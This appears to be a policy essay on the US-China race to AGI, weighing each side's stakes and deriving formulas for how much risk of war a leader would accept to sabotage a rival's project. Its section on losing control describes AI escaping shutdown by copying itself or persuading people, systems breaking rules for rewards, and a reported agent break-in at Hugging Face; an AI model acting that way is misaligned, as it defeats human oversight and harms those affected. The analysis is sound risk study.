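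Chinese AI models are already spreading abroad. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 700 million downloads and over 180,000 modified versions. It describes Chinese open models as the emerging platform for national AI projects across the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The article's estimate of the American lead, two to three months, is less reliable, since most measurements suggest a longer one. Download figures exaggerate Beijing's influence, because someone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it without China's permission. A Chinese AGI that customers could only rent would give Beijing much more power over them.

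### What American voters want

A president's stake depends partly on what voters would blame him for losing. American polls show wide support for leadership, but support falls when pollsters mention a drawback.

In 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked more than 2,000 American adults whether it would be best for the country's future to take an active part in world affairs or to stay out. About 60% chose an active part. The Reagan Institute interviewed about 2,500 American adults in late 2025 and found that 64% wanted the United States to be more engaged and take the lead in international events.

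Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults about AI in the spring of 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank. Seventy-nine percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eric Schmidt, one of the proponents of MAIM, founded the SCSP, and a sponsor worried about China would not have chosen these results.

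Survey questions about Taiwan come closest to testing Americans' willingness to fight. In 2022, the Chicago Council asked 3,106 adults how the United States should respond if China invaded the island. Of these, 76% supported sanctions and 65% supported sending more weapons, but only 40% supported sending American troops. In the Reagan Institute's 2025 survey, 60% supported committing American forces, up from 48% a year earlier. The two organizations worded their questions differently, and people may be less inclined to support sending troops when they also see a list of milder options.

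None of these polls asked people whether they would risk war to stop a Chinese laboratory. People who won't give up data security rules for a lead in AI seem unlikely to risk losing Los Angeles in a war for it. But opinion can change quickly in a crisis. Throughout 1941, most Americans told Gallup they didn't want to enter the Second World War, but after Pearl Harbor almost all supported entering it.

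### The argument that survival is at stake

Some writers think a focus on bases and standards misses the danger. Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the race to AGI puts "the free world's very survival" at stake.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in a short time. A lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

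He also expects that the leading country could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they were used. If China led, its rulers could impose their will abroad. At home, robot police and soldiers who never disobey would protect them from coups and revolts, so their dictatorship might never end. He says he doesn't know what the Party intends, but he doesn't want to depend on its good behavior.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall imagines thousands of autonomous drones killing a government's leaders overnight. A president might take a threat to their own life more seriously than a forecast about currency reserves.

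The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could mass its forces nearby for months without fear of losing a city. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for another twelve years. Military superiority let President George H. W. Bush decide whether the Iraqi regime survived, and he chose not to march on Baghdad.

Nuclear weapons would probably limit China's choice. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that they limit how far coercion can go and make contests depend more on resolve than on strength. Aschenbrenner's case therefore requires a decisive strategic advantage, not just a long lead.

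Panickssery has a different objection. He thinks that people who warn of a Chinese victory slide between three claims:

- China would conquer the United States or take control of its government.
- China would become richer and more admired, and other countries would copy its system instead of America's.
- The Party would become so secure that nobody could overthrow it.

Only conquest would threaten American survival. If other countries copied China's system, Americans would lose influence but keep their own system. A more secure Party would be bad for Chinese people who want to be rid of it, but the United States would mainly lose the option of overthrowing a foreign government, which the Pentagon says it doesn't want. In his essay, Aschenbrenner blurs this distinction by treating both an attack on American nuclear forces and a permanent dictatorship in Beijing as reasons why the free world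 might not survive.

Panickssery thinks conquest by China is very unlikely because the country has no tradition of it. He writes that, as far as he can tell, China has never attacked a country it doesn't border or tried to covertly overthrow a foreign government. He adds that it has settled most of its land border disputes peacefully, often taking the smaller share of the territory, and that it spends 1.7% of GDP on its military, compared with 3.4% for the United States.

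Some of this history is wrong. Mao's government armed and trained communist rebels in Burma and Thailand, and in the early fifteenth century a Chinese fleet fought in Sri Lanka and carried off its king. Official Chinese military budgets also leave out some spending.

Panickssery raises the best objection to his own view. A European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, but three years later it took the Philippines from Spain. One of his readers adds that a Chinese government with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously use it to take over the world if success were almost certain and the losses almost zero. The reader may be too confident. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union, though that would have meant serious losses and might have failed. Past restraint is weaker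 evidence of future restraint when an aggressor has less to lose, and a cautious president would not rely on it to keep the country safe.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this claim "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. He asks how a small advantage in a model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Anyone who tells a president that survival is at stake should be able to answer these questions.

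How much American leaders would lose also depends on how well the United States prepares. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the country become more resilient and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. If this worked, an American president would lose less from a Chinese breakthrough and have less reason to attack to prevent it.

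### What CNAS would have Washington consider

CNAS has gone further than most in discussing an attack. In its August 2026 report, lead author Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers what Washington might do if China made a "surprise technological breakthrough" and had AGI, or was about to reach it, while the United States did not.

The report's options range from theft to war. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes missile and bomb attacks as the final and most dangerous option.

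TechRadar's headline is stronger than CNAS's formal recommendation, which advises the government to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene. CNAS doesn't recommend bombing China now, and it wants diplomatic channels with Beijing that cover AGI. Its other proposals include offering countries a democracy-compatible alternative to Chinese AGI, and programs to cushion AGI's effects on society. These proposals would make little sense if a Chinese AGI meant the end of the United States.

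The conditions for an attack would also be hard to recognize if AGI emerged gradually. CNAS wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for advanced models. Without these measures, a president might have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power based on a disputed benchmark.

Chinese state media took the report as a sign of official thinking. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* compares the report's talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and points out that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, co-founded CNAS. The editorial warns that ideas from such think tanks can enter government along with the people who hold them. That does happen in Washington, but nobody has shown that the administration adopted this idea.

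### Who gains from the race story

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, charges that American companies promoted the story of a race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation.

In 2017, according to a New Yorker account cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition could cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would let China take the lead. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had military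 contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win the "AI war".

The pattern is hard to dismiss, but companies have used the same story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic, so it isn't entirely neutral either.

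After publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that came to manage more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centers. He profits if people believe his claims, but that doesn't make them false, and he may also have invested because he believed them himself. The same is true of executives who have spent ten years telling politicians that they are building the most important technology in history.

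An American leader who has heard for years that whoever wins AI wins everything may come to believe it. In a crisis he would act on what he believed, and Beijing would have to guess whether he believed the claim or was repeating a sales pitch.

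## Separate existential losses from serious ones

Few of the losses a rival's AGI could cause would be existential. The table below shows whether the leader, regime, state or nation could be lost, for each of six stakes in the three cases of lead. The Chinese rows assume America gets AGI first, and the American rows assume China does. Each row covers one stake on its own. "None" means the loss might hurt, but the leader, regime, state and nation would all survive it.

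| Stake | Short lead | Long lead | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: economic growth | None | Leader, and possibly the regime if incomes fell for years | Leader and regime, if America set out to ruin the economy |
| China: social stability | None | Leader or regime, though both would probably survive | Leader and regime, if America wanted them gone |
| China: national rejuvenation | None | Leader, and possibly the regime if Taiwan became independent | Leader, regime and state, if America took over China's defense and foreign policy |
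| US: primacy | None | Leader, by losing an election | State, if China dictated American policy |
| US: alliances | None | Leader, by losing an election | Leader, by losing an election, while allied states could lose their independence |
| US: technological preeminence | Leader, by losing an election | Leader, by losing an election | Leader, regime and state, if China could disarm America |

The short-lead column is almost empty because the side behind soon catches up.

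*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's commentary on MAIM, defines the near-total disempowerment of China as either the removal of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. These are very different losses. Britain lost its empire and its place as a leading power after 1945 but kept its independence and system of government. If China were no longer a great power, national rejuvenation would have failed and Xi might lose his job, but the Chinese state would go on. The regime appears in the long-lead cell for rejuvenation only because of Taiwan, whose independence would anger the public far more than China's loss of status.

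The table omits the nation because a conqueror with a decisive advantage would have little reason to destroy the people it had defeated. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the Allies hanged its wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo, and the American occupiers wrote it a new constitution. Japan had no independent government until 1952. But the Japanese people survived, and within a few decades they were much richer than before the war. A nation could still perish in a nuclear war, or if an AI escaped human control.

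### Why China's leaders may have more to lose

A long American lead could conceivably bring down the Party, while under a long Chinese lead America would lose its rank and a president might lose the next election. On this view, China's leaders have more at stake. Research on what happens to leaders after they lose office makes the difference look larger.

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) covers 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003, and records whether they were punished with exile, prison or death within a year of losing office. Of those who left by the normal rules, such as by retiring or losing an election, 92% escaped punishment. Only 20% of those who lost power irregularly, through coups, revolts, assassinations or foreign invasions, escaped it. About 41% of this second group went into exile, 22% went to prison or into house arrest, and 18% died.

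More recent figures are less frightening. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that 6.5% of rulers who left power in non-Western countries after 1989 went to jail and 2% died violently. These averages include peaceful retirements as well as coups, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for irregular removals. Western leaders usually fare better after leaving office. Bill and Hillary Clinton, for example, earned $140 million from speeches between 2007 and 2015.

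Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that these differences affect decisions about war. Democratic leaders fare relatively well after losing office, and their hold on office depends less on how a war turns out, so they risk less by making concessions. A dictator who expects a concession to put him in prison has a reason to keep fighting. Goemans uses this reasoning to explain why German and Russian leaders fought on in the First World War after they realized they were losing.

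Xi has reason to fear losing power, because enemies who removed him might also imprison him for life. Bo Xilai, once a contender for the top leadership, and Zhou Yongkang, who used to run domestic security, are both serving life sentences.

But the figures on punishment cover only leaders who have already lost office, so they don't measure how likely a leader is to lose it because another country built AGI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an American AGI raised Xi's chance of irregular removal by five percentage points, and a Chinese AGI raised an American president's chance of losing an election by 30. At the average rates of punishment, Xi's chance of exile, prison or death would rise by 0.05 × 0.80, or four points, and the president's by 0.30 × 0.08, or 2.4 points. The 8% is a worldwide rate and is probably too high for an American president. Xi would face the greater personal danger,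 but both increases would be small.

These data include no technology races. The nearest equivalent is defeat in a war or an international crisis, which Goemans found makes irregular removal more likely. One reason he gives is that officers who have lost a war may expect the government to reorganize the army and end their careers, or the victor to limit the army's size, and may stage a coup to prevent it. Defeat also convinces many people at once that the leader is incompetent, so each plotter can expect others to join. Sometimes the victor's troops remove the leader.

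Losing a race for AGI would not involve a beaten army, a peace treaty or an occupation. It might make Xi look incompetent, but only to people who believed the Americans had really won. Goemans also found that leaders are less often removed irregularly, such as by a coup, in richer countries and where trade is growing relative to the economy. Going by these patterns, a coup would become less likely if China kept getting richer during a long American lead, and more likely if it lost its export markets.

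The Soviet Union is a closer comparison than most of the cases in the data. It lost the race to the Moon in 1969, with much of the world watching, and fell far behind in computers in the 1970s. Yet Leonid Brezhnev stayed in office until he died in 1982. His predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, lost power in 1964, two years after he backed down in the Cuban missile crisis, but his colleagues had many other complaints about him, and they let him retire on a pension.

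Xi's China may be more fragile than Brezhnev's Soviet Union was in the 1970s. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that party-led regimes tend not to last as long when one person concentrates power in his own hands, as Xi has done. But since the Second World War, fewer than half of the leadership changes in autocracies have also ended the regime. The Party could blame Xi for losing to the Americans and carry on without him, much as it blamed the Gang of Four, a group of radical leaders around Mao's wife, after Mao died in 1976.

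So the claim that China has more to lose is most convincing for Xi himself and less so for the Party. His colleagues might have good reason to replace him rather than let him risk a war over an American laboratory, though they would have to organize against him while his security services watched them.

### Whether a decisive advantage would make the stakes equal

The difference between the two sides might disappear if the rival gained a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach this conclusion from the assumptions of Americans who want to race for superintelligence. Those Americans believe the first country to build it could defeat any other. For this to be true, that country's military power would have to grow suddenly, because rivals could match gradual gains or interfere in time. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

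Katzke and Futerman argue that if both conditions held, a nuclear-armed rival would rationally see the project as a threat to its existence. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese project. If America couldn't retaliate, it would be no better protected than China would be in the same position, despite its alliances and elections.

Leaders who are equally exposed might still suffer unequal losses, because those losses would depend on how the winner chose to use its advantage. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which America could beat any opponent, from an overwhelming one, with which it could do so while sacrificing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, an American government might leave the Party alone, because a confrontation could divert resources from very fast growth, end America's trade with China and leave American cities at some risk if a few Chinese warheads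 survived.

The two governments might also want different things from victory. Delaney thinks China would not trust America to respect its sovereignty, since America has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that it thought threatened its core interests. A victorious America might want the Party gone but accept an independent, democratic China, while a victorious China might want American forces out of Asia but not care who won the next American election. If so, defeat would end the Party, whereas Americans would lose some of their independence but keep their Constitution. But China might decide that free elections in America threatened it, and no prudent president would rely on its restraint.

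The winner could lose its regime too. Katzke and Futerman think that a system able to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to survive. Americans could therefore lose constitutional government to an American superintelligence. China's ruling elite would face a similar danger. The Politburo might be more alarmed by it than the general secretary, because he might no longer need the Politburo if he controlled such a system.

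As with job losses in China, only the difference between the two outcomes counts toward America's stake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decisive Chinese advantage had a 60% chance of ending constitutional government in America, and a decisive American advantage had a 20% chance. China getting there first would then add 40 percentage points to the risk.

In this worst case, the possible losses are too similar for an analyst to base a forecast on the difference between them. China would probably reach the worst case sooner, though, because it has fewer warheads for an enemy to find.

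### Why America may have more to lose

America holds first place, which China has not held in modern times. If China's leaders expect to catch up eventually, an American AGI might only delay them, while a Chinese AGI would take away a position Americans already have. On this view, which depends partly on psychology, America has more to lose, even if its government and independence are safe.

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. In one experiment, Kahneman and Tversky offered people an imaginary choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Eighty percent took the certain money, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing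 4,000, 92% gambled, although the average loss from gambling was 3,200.

People also tend to dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much. Leaving out the curve in their formula, which makes each extra unit matter less, the values are

value of gaining x = x

value of losing x = −2.25x

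If first place were worth 100 points to each country, an American president would feel losing it as a loss of 225 points, while a Chinese leader would feel winning it as a gain of only 100. The president might therefore take bigger risks to keep first place than the Chinese leader would take to win it.

Columbia political scientist Robert Jervis applied this idea to international politics in 1992, arguing that states usually take very high risks when they believe the alternative is a certain loss. Jack Levy of Rutgers added that people adjust quickly to gains but slowly to losses. After one country takes something from another, both may regard it as their own and fight to avoid losing it.

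Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 fits this pattern. Its army had conquered large parts of China, and its leaders had come to see these conquests as necessary to their country's position. The United States cut off Japan's oil and demanded a withdrawal. Japan's leaders saw withdrawal as an unbearable loss, while American leaders saw it as a return to the way things had been. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor although many of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war.

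China's leaders could see themselves as losing in the same way, because whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on what they compare it with. Suppose they expect China's economy to grow from 63% of America's today to 80% in ten years, but an American AGI holds it to 70%. They would be seven points above today's level but ten points below what they expected. If loss aversion makes losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, that ten-point loss would weigh as much as a 22.5-point gain.

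Chinese leaders could also measure their losses from a much older reference point, the early nineteenth century, when China had the world's largest economy. The Party teaches that foreigners then humiliated China for a hundred years, and it promises that national rejuvenation will recover what China lost. Chinese leaders describe Taiwan as part of that loss, since Japan took it in 1895 and China has yet to recover it. An American president who sees Taiwan's self-rule as the status quo and a Chinese leader who sees it as the continuation of a theft could both feel that they were defending what was theirs.

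Prospect theory may also not describe governments well. Levy warned that its evidence came mostly from individuals making simple choices with known odds, and that it is hard to identify a leader's reference point without looking at what he did. An analyst who infers the reference point from the leader's actions can make the theory fit almost any decision. Still, politicians seem to share the biases the theory describes. Lior Sheffer and colleagues found in 2018 that elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common decision-making errors.

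Some historians and political scientists reach a similar conclusion by considering only power. Rendall and colleagues write that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, citing the political scientist Dale Copeland. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argued that a dominant military power is most likely to start a major war when it expects a deep decline. He thinks Germany did so in 1914 because its leaders feared Russia's growth. But when America overtook Britain around the same time, Britain made concessions instead of fighting. A country can tolerate second place if it doesn't expect the new leader to attack it.

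America may well have more rank to lose. That doesn't make its overall stake larger, because leaders value more than rank, and China's leaders don't accept that first place belongs to America. Loss aversion is a reason to worry about a crisis in which both sides feel they are losing, but it is less useful for judging which side has more at stake.

### Losing control of the AI

Neither country would be safe from its own AGI, even if it built one first. Rendall and colleagues explain that designers may give an AI the wrong goals, or train it to behave well without knowing why it does so. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could destroy people without hating them, for example by using up resources they need to live. People might not be able to turn it off, since it could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it running.

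In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though it might fall short of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also point to existing systems that knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. They cite reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The incident suggests that developers can't yet rely on their systems to stay within limits, though it was far from a threat to national survival.

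Katzke and Futerman point out that anyone who expects superintelligence to defeat a great power's armed forces should also expect it to be able to defeat the forces of the country that owns it, though they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. The sudden leap that would give one country a decisive advantage would also make control hardest, and a race would add pressure to use the system before it was ready.

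This shared danger lowers the value of winning. Let W be the value a leader puts on his own country's success, L the value he puts on living with the rival's AGI, and c the chance that the AI escapes human control, whoever builds it. If he counts an escape as worth zero, then

stake = (1 − c) × (W − L)

If W is 100 and L is 20, the stake is 80 when c, the chance of escape, is zero. The stake falls to 60 when c is 25%, and to zero when c is 100%, because then it no longer matters who wins.

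The chance that an AGI escapes control may depend on who builds it and how quickly. Rendall and colleagues describe Aschenbrenner's argument that a large American lead would leave time for safety work. A president who trusted American developers more than Chinese ones would have another reason to want America to win. But a rushed project could be more dangerous than a rival's careful one.

Suppose a rushed American project had a 50% chance of producing an AGI that escaped human control, and a careful Chinese project had a 10% chance. A president who valued winning at 100, living with a Chinese AGI at 60 and an escape at 0 should prefer to come second, because 0.9 × 60 is 54 and 0.5 × 100 is 50. If he valued living with a Chinese AGI at 20, he would prefer the rushed project by 50 to 18. So a leader who exaggerates what he would lose to a rival may accept a much greater risk of losing control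 of AGI, and he could lose the nation as well as the race if that happened.

A contained AGI accident might hurt one country more than the other. CNAS lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power between them. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, fallout spread across much of Europe, but the Soviet Union suffered most of the damage. Mikhail Gorbachev, its last leader, wrote twenty years later that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse.

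## Work out how stakes make a threat more or less credible

Suppose a gang demands $1,000 from a shopkeeper and threatens to burn down his shop, worth $50,000, if he refuses. He expects to lose less by refusing if he thinks the chance of a fire is below 2%. If the gang demands $10,000, that threshold rises to 20%. The more he would lose by giving in, the greater the risk of fire he has reason to accept.

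*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) analyzed threats as a game of this kind. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then punish him or let it go. Ellsberg pointed out that most threats are somewhat implausible because carrying them out also hurts the person who made them. Political scientists call the shopkeeper's limit his critical risk. A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AGI project has a similar limit, its tolerable risk, because sabotage could start a war.

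### The side with more at stake

*Conflict among Nations* (1977), Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of 16 crises, compares the two sides' critical risks, meaning the greatest risk of war each would run rather than give in. In theory, the side with the higher critical risk should hold out longer. In 1898, for example, a small French expedition occupied Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and Britain demanded that it leave. British leaders thought a rival there could threaten Egypt. The French government decided the fort wasn't worth a war and withdrew. But Britain also had a much stronger navy, so its larger stake may not have decided the outcome.

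Robert Jervis thought that when two sides can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, which one has more at stake matters more than which one is stronger militarily, and that the side defending what it already has usually has more at stake. With AGI, it is hard to say which side that is. If China threatened an American data center, Chinese leaders would say they were defending their independence, and Americans would say they were defending their own territory.

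Vesna Danilovic's *The sources of threat credibility in extended deterrence* (2001) tested the effect of interests statistically, using major powers' attempts to protect other states between 1895 and 1985. A power's interests in the disputed region strongly affected both whether a confrontation began and how it ended. This is good evidence that stakes matter, but the data concern threats to defend territory, and half of the period came before nuclear weapons. Nobody has comparable data on threats to stop research.

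### Power, interests and past behavior

The record of nuclear threats fits the theory less well. *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (Betts, 1987) examined vague American threats in crises over Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Strait and the Middle East. In March 1955, for example, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons like any other munition. He was trying to protect small islands that Taiwan's government held just off the Chinese coast. China surely cared more about its own coast than Americans did, but it eased the crisis the next month, and Taiwan still holds the main ones. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, though, and Mao may not have planned to take the islands anyway.

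Researchers still disagree about how much nuclear superiority helps in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig argues that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to get its way, while Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons don't help countries compel others. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) contrasts these views and warns against looking for a single logic that explains every crisis.

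*The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) argues that leaders judge threats by present power and interests, and tests this against German decisions in the 1930s. German leaders took British and French threats seriously while the Allies had the stronger forces, and stopped once Germany gained the advantage. Whether Britain and France had kept their word in the past mattered much less.

If he is right, America shouldn't draw much comfort from China's mild response to its chip controls, because an AGI that could disarm China would threaten a much larger interest than a chip shortage does. China's leaders couldn't rely on past American caution either. A government that once bluffed over a minor interest may be serious about a vital one, though its past conduct can still help an analyst learn what it values.

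A large stake also adds little credibility to a threat that a government can't carry out. Henry Kissinger wrote in the 1960s, in a remark quoted in CSBA's *Credibility Matters*, that deterrence is the product of power, the will to use it, and the opponent's assessment of both, so it fails if any one of them is zero. A formula for the tolerable risk should likewise equal zero if any one of its factors is zero.

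### Deriving the tolerable risk

Count the cost of a general war between the United States and China as 1, as the leader making the decision sees it. Then let

- V be the value of his stake, as a share of that cost;
- q be the chance, in his opinion, that the rival's AGI will take the stake from him;
- s be the share of that chance which acting would remove;
- r be the risk of war that acting would add.

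If he does nothing, he expects to lose q × V. If he acts, he still expects to lose the part of this that acting doesn't prevent, and he adds the risk of war:

expected loss from waiting = q × V

expected loss from acting = (1 − s) × q × V + r

Acting is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which happens when

r < s × q × V

The right-hand side is the largest added risk of war that a leader should accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese leader values his stake at 0.8, where avoiding a general war is worth 1. He thinks an American AGI has a 30% chance of taking that stake from him, and that sabotage would halve that chance. He should then accept an added risk of war of up to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 12%.

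Suppose an American president has less at stake, at 0.3, and also sees a 30% chance of losing it. He expects an attack to remove 70% of the danger, because American forces have a longer reach and China would struggle to replace the chips. His tolerable risk is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 6%. With these numbers, China's threat is more credible.

But if Chinese leaders doubt that AGI is coming, q might be only 5%. Their tolerable risk then falls to 2%, a third of America's, even though they are as attached to the Party as before. With the other numbers unchanged, China's tolerable risk is below America's whenever q is less than about 16%. An analyst who knows only that Chinese leaders have more to lose can't tell whose threat is more credible.

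The table shows what happens when the other terms change. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | V | q | s | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, starting case | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% |
| China doubts AGI | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2% |
| China fears only slower growth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3% |
| America has dispersed its data centers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| America, starting case | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.3% |
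| America fears that China could disarm it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 16.8% |
| China could rebuild quickly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8% |

V can also rise because war becomes less damaging. If AI gave America a missile defense that halved the damage it expected from a war, V would double from 0.3 to 0.6 and the tolerable risk would rise to 12.6%. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) similarly concluded that ordinary missile defenses would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely unless they were extremely effective, because Washington would press its interests harder.

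V could even be greater than 1. A leader who believed "Better dead than Red" would prefer the war to the loss, but under the formula he should still wait if he thought the loss unlikely or an attack useless.

The 12% figure may be realistic, even though it is only slightly below the one-in-six risk of a turn of Russian roulette and a whole country is at stake. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he meant it, some leaders tolerate far more than 12%, though he may not have realized how high the odds were until he was already in the crisis.

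### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the stake and the war as separate losses, but a country that has fought a nuclear war may have little left to lose to a rival's AGI. Correcting for this raises China's limit from 12% to 13.6%, a change well within the error of any guess about q.

A bigger problem is that the formula only compares one act with doing nothing. Leaders usually have several options, and another might be better than both. Suppose China could launch a cyberattack that removed 20% of the danger and added a 1% risk of war, or a missile attack that removed 50% and added a 10% risk. Either would be better than doing nothing, but the cyberattack has a net benefit of 0.048 − 0.01, or 0.038, compared with only 0.02 for the missile attack. Even a leader with a great deal at stake should therefore choose the cyberattack.

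Kenkel and Schram (2024) find something similar in their models of nuclear crises. When states can compete only by running risks, the more determined side runs more risk and does better. But when states can also use lower-level measures, the more determined side may choose less risky or less decisive ones. So an analyst who sees China building up its ability to sabotage data centers can't conclude from this that China cares too little to bomb them.

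The formula also leaves out timing. A leader who tolerates a 12% risk today might still wait six months to find out whether the rival's project works. He would be less willing to wait if the rival were about to move its computers underground, since s would then fall. Leaders may also face some risk of war even if they do nothing. An attack could make a rival that had planned to leave them alone decide to destroy them, in which case s could be negative.

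Real leaders don't know any of these numbers, and they have to convince other people. A general secretary whose own V is 0.8 may need the cooperation of officers whose V is 0.2.

### The target has something at stake too

The target of a threat has reasons to keep going. Suppose America values finishing its AGI project at 0.3, on the scale where a general war costs 1, and expects a Chinese attack to cost it 0.2, including the danger of escalation. If a is the chance that China attacks, continuing is better than stopping as long as

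(1 − a) × 0.3 > a × 0.2

America should therefore continue unless it thinks the chance of attack is above 60%. If it values the project at 0.6, that threshold rises to 75%. China's threat could be credible enough to alarm American leaders and still fail to stop the project.

America also has a stake in retaliating, since it would have to worry about further attacks if it let China bomb its data centers. If China expects retaliation, its estimate of the risk of war from attacking might rise from 8% to 20%. That is more than the 12% it would accept, so America's stake in retaliating would deter the attack. But if China still believed the risk was 8%, it would attack, and the risk of war would be much higher than its leaders had intended.

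Neither government needs to plan a nuclear war for this to happen. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a state can credibly threaten to start something that might get out of control, even though it can't credibly threaten to destroy itself along with its enemy. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* applies the idea to conventional fighting over assets that neither side would deliberately launch a nuclear first strike to keep. Missile strikes on a data center could get out of control in this way.

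Powell turned Schelling's idea into a mathematical model. He defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. If w is what it gains by winning, g what it loses by giving in and d what it loses in a disaster, then

resolve = (w + g) / (w + d)

With w at 10, g at 20 and d at 290, resolve is (w + g)/(w + d) = 30/300, or 10%. A state with nothing to gain from winning has a resolve of g/d, which equals V. The tolerable risk is lower than V because a leader considering a preventive attack isn't sure that he would otherwise lose the stake, or that attacking would save it.

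In the model, a crisis resembles an auction in which both bidders pay, whoever wins. The risk rises until one side gives up, and by then both have been exposed to it. A state that knows it is less determined therefore gives way before a crisis starts, so crises happen only when the two sides aren't sure which of them is more determined. By this reasoning, the most dangerous situation might be one in which China had more at stake but Chinese officials kept expressing doubts about AGI, so that each government thought it could outlast the other.

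Higher stakes on both sides make such a crisis worse, because each government holds out longer. But the risk states run may be far below their limits. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It can't be sure that holding out a little longer will make the other side quit, so it quits before it reaches its limit.

In a later model by Powell, the challenger chooses how much military power to use, and using more power creates more danger. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If China believed that Americans cared deeply about their data centers, it might choose sabotage over missiles, or not attack at all.

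Stakes can therefore raise or lower the chance of war. Signorino and Tarar (2006) found in historical data on deterrence that many factors raise the probability of war over part of their range and lower it over another. The size of the demand also matters. Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that stronger states make riskier demands and so fail more often. If an American president demanded that China close every advanced AI laboratory, Xi would have less reason to comply than if the president asked for a pause in a single project.

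### How to make a large stake believable

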